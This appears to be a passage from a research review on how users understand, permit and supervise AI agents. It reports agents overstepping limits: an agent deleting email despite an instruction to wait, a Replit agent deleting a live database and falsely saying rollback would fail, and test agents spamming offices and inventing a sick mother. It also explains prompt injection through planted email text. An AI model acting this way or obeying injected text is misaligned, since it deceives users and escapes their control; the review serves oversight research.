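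Other actions are permanent from the start. An email can't be taken back once a stranger has read it. A simulation by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, shows how an agent could do this kind of damage while pursuing its user's actual goal. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to get a £350 refund for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. They could read the live web, but the testers intercepted their outgoing messages and simulated the replies.

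One assistant, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of the local member of parliament. Another, Fable 5.1, told five organisations that the user's mother was ill and falsely claimed that this was why the request was late. A chatbot might have drafted the same messages, but the user would have had to send them herself, and she would probably have stopped well before sending 50 to one office. The test used a single, impossible task and no real person received the messages, so it can't show how often agents behave like this.

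The accounts an agent can use limit the damage it can do, whatever task the user has in mind. If a user connects an agent to her email to sort newsletters, it may also be able to read a letter from her clinic and reply to her landlord. Email access often extends to other accounts, because many websites send password resets by email. Thinking of the agent as "the thing that does my newsletters" leaves out this wider access.

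Limiting an agent's access reduces the harm it can do, even if the agent is no more accurate. An agent that can only move messages into a folder can sort them badly, but it can't send one to the user's employer.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

People other than the user can also influence what her agent does. Anyone can send her an email, and when the agent reads it, the software adds its text to the same sequence of tokens as her request. If the email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if she had written it. This is called prompt injection, a term the programmer Simon Willison introduced in 2022. The instruction can also be in a web page or a shared document, sometimes formatted so that a human reader wouldn't see it.

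Developers train models to disregard such instructions and add filters to catch them, which stops many attempts but not all. Willison later used the term "lethal trifecta" for the particularly dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that can read and send a user's email has all three.

Users who think of a chatbot as a secretary or a search engine are not prepared for an agent that may follow instructions in the messages it reads. A careful secretary who opened a stranger's letter telling her to forward all the contracts would throw it away or call the police, and a search engine would only display it. Users who hold either view will think hard about what they ask the agent to do and much less about what they let it read. Asking for a summary of unread mail seems harmless, but it exposes the agent to instructions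 from anyone who has written to the user.

An agent's error rate on ordinary messages does not show how often it will fail when attacked. It may handle 99% of normal messages correctly and still fail on one that somebody wrote to make it fail. Attackers can also make many attempts, so a message that works on one agent in a thousand would succeed about a thousand times if it reached a million agents.

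*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some ShellBench tasks included planted malicious instructions, and that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. That figure covers every kind of safety failure on every task, so it doesn't show how often the planted instructions worked.

### What users know about agents

In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Michelle Brachman and colleagues studied what 24 people from a large international technology company knew, and wanted to know, about an agentic chatbot they used to search for information. According to the summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 participants talked about search when they explained the system and only nine mentioned ideas such as language models. The participants often judged answers by their length and were highly confident in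 wrong ones, much like people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

The participants wanted to know how the system found its sources and ranked them by importance. Sixteen wanted more detail about its logic, but only 11 of them opened the available details. People may ask for explanations that they won't read, or the details may have been too hard to reach.

Participants used this chatbot to search, so a search engine was a reasonable model of it. The study therefore shows that people apply the search-engine model to agentic products, but not what happens when the product can change something. Knowing the sources helps a user judge an answer, but before an agent acts on her inbox, she also needs to know what it will change and whether she can undo it.

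*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people who had never used an agent. They generally didn't know what would happen when they sent a prompt, and they hesitated because it might set off something unnecessary or excessive. The researchers call this "prompt gambling". Some participants wrote a very detailed prompt to stop the agent from going astray. Others split the task up and sent only the first step, but the agents treated that step as the whole task, and the participants felt trapped. Some of Seymour and colleagues' participants also split tasks up this way with Copilot.

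The participants worked out what the agents could do mainly by watching them act, because the screen gave few clues beforehand. People learn about chatbots the same way, but a mistake made while learning to use an agent may be one the user can't undo, such as sending an email.

### Students and an agent that sent email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested how much people trust an agent with different jobs. The 20 participants were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student completed five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

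| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Afterwards, 14 of the 20 participants rated OpenClaw as more capable than a normal chatbot, and 18 rated it as more risky. At least 12 must have given both answers, so most participants did not equate greater capability with greater safety. Their demand for confirmation was high for the email and moderate or low for the other tasks. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was specific to the task.

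When asked what had been confusing or risky, all 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

Whether the agent lacked authorisation is debatable, since the task was to have it write and send the email. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The students apparently took "send an email" to mean drafting one and checking before sending it, as a considerate assistant might, but the agent carried out the instruction as given. If that is how they understood it, their mental model was wrong about what the agent would do, and a preview would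 have corrected it before any harm was done.

Eight students were also surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule as a file, and one said the agent had failed to mention it. The file was harmless and easy to delete, but users can only delete a file if they know it exists.

The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email, since the students trusted the agent far more with the graded assignment. They suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others. That is plausible, but the study compared an action with advice, because in the assignment task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. A better test would have the agent submit the assignment in one condition and save a private draft in another.

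Other differences may have contributed. The students rated the email task as the least successful of the five, at 3.70, while the others scored 4.30 or higher. This could have lowered their trust in the agent on that task. Task order may also have had an effect, since everyone did the tasks in the same order. The strong demand for confirmation was also partly a response to this version of OpenClaw, which had just sent an email without asking.

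Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be at least as cautious. They may be, but users can be cautious about an action only if they know the agent might take it. A lay user who assumes that every agent shows a draft before acting would see no reason to ask for one.

### Two deletions

Expertise does not reliably prevent these mistakes. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whose job as a director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory was to make AI systems behave as intended, wrote on social media that OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

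Yue trusted the agent because the same setup had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. By her account, its contents filled the context window, and the software condensed the conversation to make room, losing her instruction to wait. She called it a rookie mistake.

Her inference from the test inbox resembles the one from the lease to the receipts. Handling the two inboxes seemed to require the same ability, but only the larger one tested whether the system would retain the instruction. She surely knew that a model's context has a limit, but that general knowledge evidently didn't make her think of this particular failure. A single case can't show whether experts make such mistakes less often than other people.

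In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a product he had been enthusiastic about. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but it worked when he tried it.

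The deletion was a wrong action that took effect before Lemkin could object, while the false statement about the rollback was a wrong answer that would have led him to lose the data only if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy can make the same mistake without destroying the live data, whatever its user believes about the agent.

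## How users grant permissions to agents and watch over them

Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was only text in the agent's context, so the agent could lose it. A permission prompt is more dependable because the product's software blocks an action until she clicks "allow" or "deny". But it protects her only if she understands what the agent is about to do, can foresee the consequences, and still reads the prompts by the fiftieth request.

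### What a prompt shows

Many permission prompts don't describe the action in terms that would let a lay user judge it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and a few ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

Even people who can read a command may not see what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. One permission prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports and automatic approval in 80. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they show ways that prompts fail but can't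 be used to estimate how often they do.

Users can understand a permission request written in plain language and still miss its consequences. The user with the crowded inbox would understand a request to delete 2,300 messages containing the word "unsubscribe", but she would still have to realize that they might include her receipts.

A user who grants a permission also has to predict what the agent will do with it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with software practitioners who had predicted wrongly. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another denied several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. A user who clicks "deny" may mean "don't do this in any way", while the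 software blocks only that command.

### Attention after many requests

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls the third problem approval fatigue. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and an attentive user would have approved those too, so the high approval rate is not proof of carelessness.

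A better test is to plant a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, and in each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

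Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their own. The company doesn't say how often testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end.

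### Rules that users set in advance

Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that the agents tended towards two extremes. Users could answer frequent prompts, or leave the decisions to an automatic reviewer that they could barely see into or control. ChatGPT's agent mode operates a remote browser, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser.

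A third option is for users to decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed before the data came in. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant that tried to take 18 actions over one day.

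Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks the assistant had been given, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks. The assistant tried to buy a lounge pass and travel insurance, call the airport, delete an old timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, but the permission system differed:

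- **Approving each action.** These 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** A language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. This group had 44 people.
- **Own rules.** These 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

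| | Approving each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review, though the second difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but they don't explain the gap with people who approved each action, which was 25 points in the original randomised sample. However, that sample included only 16 people who set rules.

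None of the systems blocked much useful work. People who approved each action let 94% of the necessary actions go ahead, and those with automatic review let 97% go ahead. "Never" rules stopped only 11 of the 385 necessary actions in the rules group. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they didn't reliably save time, because participants spent roughly half a minute setting them. The time saved would presumably grow over weeks of use.

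The rules failed to stop overreach mainly because participants had used them to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 overreaching actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved nine-tenths of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

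When a prompt about an overreaching action appeared, people with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who approved each action and 46% for those with automatic review. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people whose rule was "never" saw no prompt and would probably have refused. But some difference remains when everyone is counted. The assistant got to read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%) and 12 of the 34 who approved each action (35%). Perhaps people who had set rules felt that they had already dealt with safety and treated the prompts as a formality, though the experiment can't show whether they did.

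Some approvals of overreaching actions may have been reasonable. These actions only had to go beyond the assigned tasks, and a real traveller might be glad that the assistant called the airport, which 88% of participants who were asked to approve each action allowed. Participants also weren't risking their own money or messages. Still, some participants with rules approved things they had said they didn't want. Before the task, they had answered "never" to examples matching 56 of the overreaching actions they were later asked to approve, and they approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds on seeing the particular case, or they may have approved it without much thought.

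Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control did not indicate how much overreach they had stopped. The automatic reviewer picked out every overreaching action and spared people eight of the 18 prompts. They still blocked no more of these actions than people who had to answer all 18, so identifying a risky action does little good if the user then approves it.

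"Ask" seems cautious, and it is a sensible choice for users who can't foresee what an agent will request, but its protection depends entirely on how they respond to the prompt. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary action, but participants had no way of knowing that the day's tasks wouldn't require that information.

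### What skilled users do

If people approved too much only because they didn't understand the commands, programmers should make that mistake much less often. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns were more widespread.

The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files, logs and on-screen reasoning, and had little basis for judging an agent's work when the changes weren't visible. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood an agent's behaviour only partly or not at all. By contrast, 73% of survey respondents claimed full understanding, but 63% also doubted whether agents' reports of their own actions were accurate.

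About 48% of respondents who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) Most took more care with riskier requests: 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected.

Trust and fatigue made some users less careful. A third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, read nothing and only tested whether the result worked. These are self-reports, so the true amount of skimming is probably higher.

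Of the practitioners asked, 59% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which many users of Muse have connected. The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who uses an agent to write code rarely needs it to read her email. But the figure suggests that people who work with agents professionally don't regard inbox access as a minor setting.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete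 data or read a password while it works without leaving any sign in the code.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more requests. This is evidence against the idea that a few frightening stories will make people more careful, though it isn't enough to conclude that hearing about incidents makes them less so.

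Ignorance therefore isn't the only cause of careless approval, and teaching lay users to read commands would remove only one of the obstacles. Skill can still help, though. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, so people could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

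Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Knowing the subject did help, which makes lay users better placed to oversee agents than they might seem. The user with the crowded inbox knows better than any developer which of her messages matter, but she can use that knowledge only if she sees the messages before the agent deletes them.

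### Noticing that an agent is misleading

An agent may also give its user a false picture of what it is doing because a third party has tampered with it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often people notice. They had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that had secretly been compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

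They also compared three warnings:

| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
| --- | --- |
| A notice shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% |

Even these figures overstate how many people noticed, because answering "unsure" counted as noticing. Only 2.7% of participants could correctly explain what had gone wrong. The notice at the start had little effect partly because most people did not take it in. Only 24% remembered seeing it.

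The paper says in one place that about 100 people saw each warning, and in another that the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. Only the second set of sizes fits its overall rate of 14.1%. With those sizes, both stronger warnings, the reminder and the alert, beat the notice by more than chance would usually produce, but they differed from each other by only about three people. Interrupting someone may work better than a constant reminder, but this study can't establish that.

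The interrupting alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, but a real product may lack software that can recognise a deception. Since every task contained a deception, the results also don't show how often the same alerts would turn people against an honest agent.

Li and colleagues describe an "expert's paradox", in which participants with advanced technical expertise noticed less than the others. With the notice at the start, for example, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for the others. These gaps are too small to show that expertise does harm, but like the surveys of developers, they show no clear benefit from it. Participants who did notice something had started out trusting AI slightly less (3.7 versus 4.0 on a five-point scale) and were more likely to have had bad experiences with it. Some participants took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system and trusted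 it more.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Users can supervise an agent in other ways besides clicking "allow". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, who also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the results. A user who stops answering prompts may have stopped supervising the agent or may be supervising it in another way.

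Usage records show such a change but leave its meaning open. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

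Anthropic reads this as a reasonable change of method. New users check every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, emphasized instead that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Over 20 turns, they interrupt an average of 1.8 times, compared with once for new users.

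Users may interrupt an agent more often without watching it more closely. Someone who approves each step can stop an action by denying it, but once she turns off the approval prompts, she can only stop it by interrupting, so some increase in interruptions would be expected even if she paid no more attention. The company adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards manual approval. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but preventing harm was not itself among the common reasons.

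*SWE-chat* (2026), which used independent records of coding sessions, found that users frequently interrupted and corrected agents, even when the agents wrote all the code. But that code introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The people and projects also differed between the two kinds of work, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole gap. Still, many vulnerabilities evidently got through despite users' frequent corrections.

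If testers caught about one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the session went on, users lose little protection when they stop approving each step. This is the strongest argument that the shift is reasonable. Users may even gain some protection if they give that attention to the plan, which people do seem to read, or to the few actions they couldn't undo.

The case for relying on users to intervene is weaker, because they can act only on problems they notice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people readily dealt with defects that made a check fail but missed most of those that didn't. A visible failure also kept them alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second figure is based on six people, so it is only tentative evidence.

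Watching an agent work is also difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped, often because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

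Reading an agent's log afterwards isn't a reliable way to catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and a participant believed the log although the cart held only two. The researchers later designed a clearer display, and the 12 people who tried it found errors faster. However, their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

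A reasonable shift should also depend on the stakes, with users watching the riskiest actions most closely. Wu and colleagues' survey found some sign of this. In it, 21% often let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for internet access and connected tools. But developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who gave agents more freedom also didn't use more safeguards to compensate. These two findings look more like complacency, at least for some developers.

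Each reading is probably right about different people, but usage records alone can't show which reading applies to whom. That would require an experiment that plants harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and counts how many each group stops before they cause damage, whether by denying a request or by interrupting the agent.

The evidence for supervising agents less closely comes almost entirely from programming, where people can test the result and usually restore an earlier version. Someone who lets an agent handle her email has no test to run, and nothing visibly fails when the agent deletes the wrong message. She may also soon see fewer of the permission prompts that users tire of. In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many lay users will start with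 an automated check approving actions for them.

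## What corrects users' mental models and their trust

A permission prompt asks a user to judge one action with whatever understanding of the agent she already has. Other remedies are meant to improve that understanding or make her use it. The simplest is a notice that she is talking to an AI, and the most demanding make her think about a question before she can see the AI's answer. A remedy can change what people believe about the AI, how much they say they trust it, or which of its answers they accept, but it often changes one without the others.

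### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The European Union now requires the notice by law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. This duty had no grace period, as Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* points out. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content had one until 2 December for systems already on the market.

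Disclosing that a system is an AI protects people who might otherwise be deceived, such as a shop assistant who answers a call from a customer's AI agent. It does little for ChatGPT users, who already know they are using an AI. In most of the experiments on trust, participants knew they were dealing with an AI and still accepted wrong answers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an AI label did not noticeably weaken the effect of flattery.

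A user who has read the notice can still believe that the chatbot looks up its answers in a database, or that an agent will always show her an email before sending it. General warnings that AI can make mistakes help a little more. But *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* reports that users dislike these warnings, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that people often accept wrong answers despite the warnings.

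### Machines, tools and companions

A short lesson can convey more than a notice. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three video lessons, each under five minutes long, on Americans without specialist knowledge of AI. All three had the same narrator and the same account of how language models learn from data. One then explained the mechanism that generates the text, one described the tasks that language models are good for, and one presented the models as possible companions with intentions. A fourth group saw no video.

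In November 2024, 470 people rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised these ratings, though only for some kinds of capacity:

| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

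The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had also drawn conclusions beyond what the video told them. Weizenbaum expected that explaining how a program works would dispel the illusion of a mind, but the machine video, which gave a few minutes of explanation, did not lower the ratings.

Viewers of the companion video had learned to see more of a mind in language models, but they reported the least trust in the models' output, at 4.31 out of 7. Viewers of the tool video reported the most, at 4.77.

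In August 2025 the researchers showed the videos to 604 new participants, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time they also tested reliance by asking participants eight factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Participants answered each question after reading a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with an explanation that contradicted itself, for instance by describing the dive site and then mentioning a complete ban on diving.

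Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos did not significantly change this. Agreement fell from 85% when the explanation was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself. The drop was larger among people who had seen the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

Viewers of the machine video may have read more critically, but this result doesn't show that they relied less on *wrong* answers. Half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them all would have been no more accurate than accepting them all. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error. The researchers measured reliance soon after the video, so the effect may not last.

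Using Theta changed some people's beliefs too. Viewers of the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41 if they answered the questions first, compared with 5.83 if they gave the ratings first. The tool group showed a similar fall. Seeing a system contradict itself may therefore correct an exaggerated idea of its intelligence, although the effect was not significant across all groups combined.

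### Knowing about AI and knowing when to rely on it

The machine video was in effect a very short AI literacy course. In the first experiment, it made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15, compared with 4.70 without a video). In the second, it didn't change their overall reliance. Other research also suggests that people who know more about AI don't necessarily judge it better.

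*Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people with lower AI literacy, defined as objective knowledge about AI, are typically more willing to use it, contrary to what most people expect. These people were also more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities. The researchers conclude that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that marketing that stresses the magic may lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

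Despite these results, teaching people about AI may not cure over-reliance, because being willing to use a system is different from accepting its wrong answers. For *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test with AI. Participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without help, but they overestimated their own scores by about four. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which cites this work, uses the term "metacognitive decoupling" for a mismatch between how well people perform with AI and how well they think they perform.

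Both findings can be true because they concern different decisions. Someone who knows how language models work may be less inclined to ask one for a wedding speech, but when she uses one for a logic problem, she may be too sure that she has caught its mistakes. The findings are correlations, so neither shows what effect a course in AI would have.

Knowing general facts about AI isn't enough for a user to decide whether to rely on a particular answer. The user with the blood-pressure tablets may know that a chatbot generates likely tokens and sometimes makes things up. She can conclude that its answer about ibuprofen might be wrong, but she needs a leaflet or a pharmacist to find out whether it is.

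Users also have to realise that they should check an answer. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes evidence that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially if they are new to a subject. Teaching users about tokens probably won't restore that sense of difficulty.

General knowledge helps more when the same action is right in every case. For example, a user who learns that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memory ChatGPT saved from it can use this whenever she wants to remove something.

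### Explanations

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people are usually unwilling to make the effort to check the reasons an AI system gives for a recommendation. Designers of earlier systems hoped that people would read these reasons and notice when they were faulty, since an explanation, unlike general knowledge, is about the answer in question. People instead form an overall impression of how competent the system is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

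An explanation can therefore raise trust in a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 study led by Sunnie Kim, found the same for answers from a language model. Chen and colleagues took their questions from that study. The longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment similarly raised readers' confidence.

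Explanations expose some errors. Participants could spot Theta's contradictions without knowing anything about diving. But the explanations gave them little help in judging whether an answer was right. They agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

An explanation is most useful when the reader can check it easily. If a chatbot adds up a user's receipts and lists the amounts, she can compare the list with the receipts. But she can't check three fluent paragraphs about how ibuprofen affects the kidneys herself.

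### Admitting doubt

A chatbot can also state how sure it is. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. A fourth group had no AI and mostly searched the web. In one of the AI groups, half of the engine's answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, a random half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

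First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, close to the 74.2% accuracy of people without the AI. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. First-person hedges reduced reliance without changing how trustworthy people said the AI was, though they made people less willing to use it (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25).

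An exploratory analysis of right and wrong answers gives estimates of both errors:

| Answers | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group that saw no hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, with a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, with a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |

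People who saw first-person hedges on some answers accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge than people who saw no hedges at all, so they seem to have become warier of the unhedged answers too.

Because the hedges were random, they gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the engine was wrong half the time, so extra caution usually helped. In the first-person group, a hedge reduced over-reliance by 8.4 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 3.0. If these effects were the same for other systems, random hedges would improve accuracy only when more than about 26% of a system's answers were wrong (3.0/(8.4 + 3.0)). With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, hedging 100 answers would stop a user from accepting about 0.4 wrong answers and lead her to reject about 2.9 more right ones. A fairly reliable chatbot should therefore hedge only when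 its confidence is low, as in the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues examined.

How an AI words its confidence greatly affects how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's".

Language models have tended to use the confident end of this range. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this partly to training, in which human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid wording that makes people less willing to use their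 products. Even so, Microsoft's guidance page for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges. It also recommends testing them on real users, because such measures can backfire.

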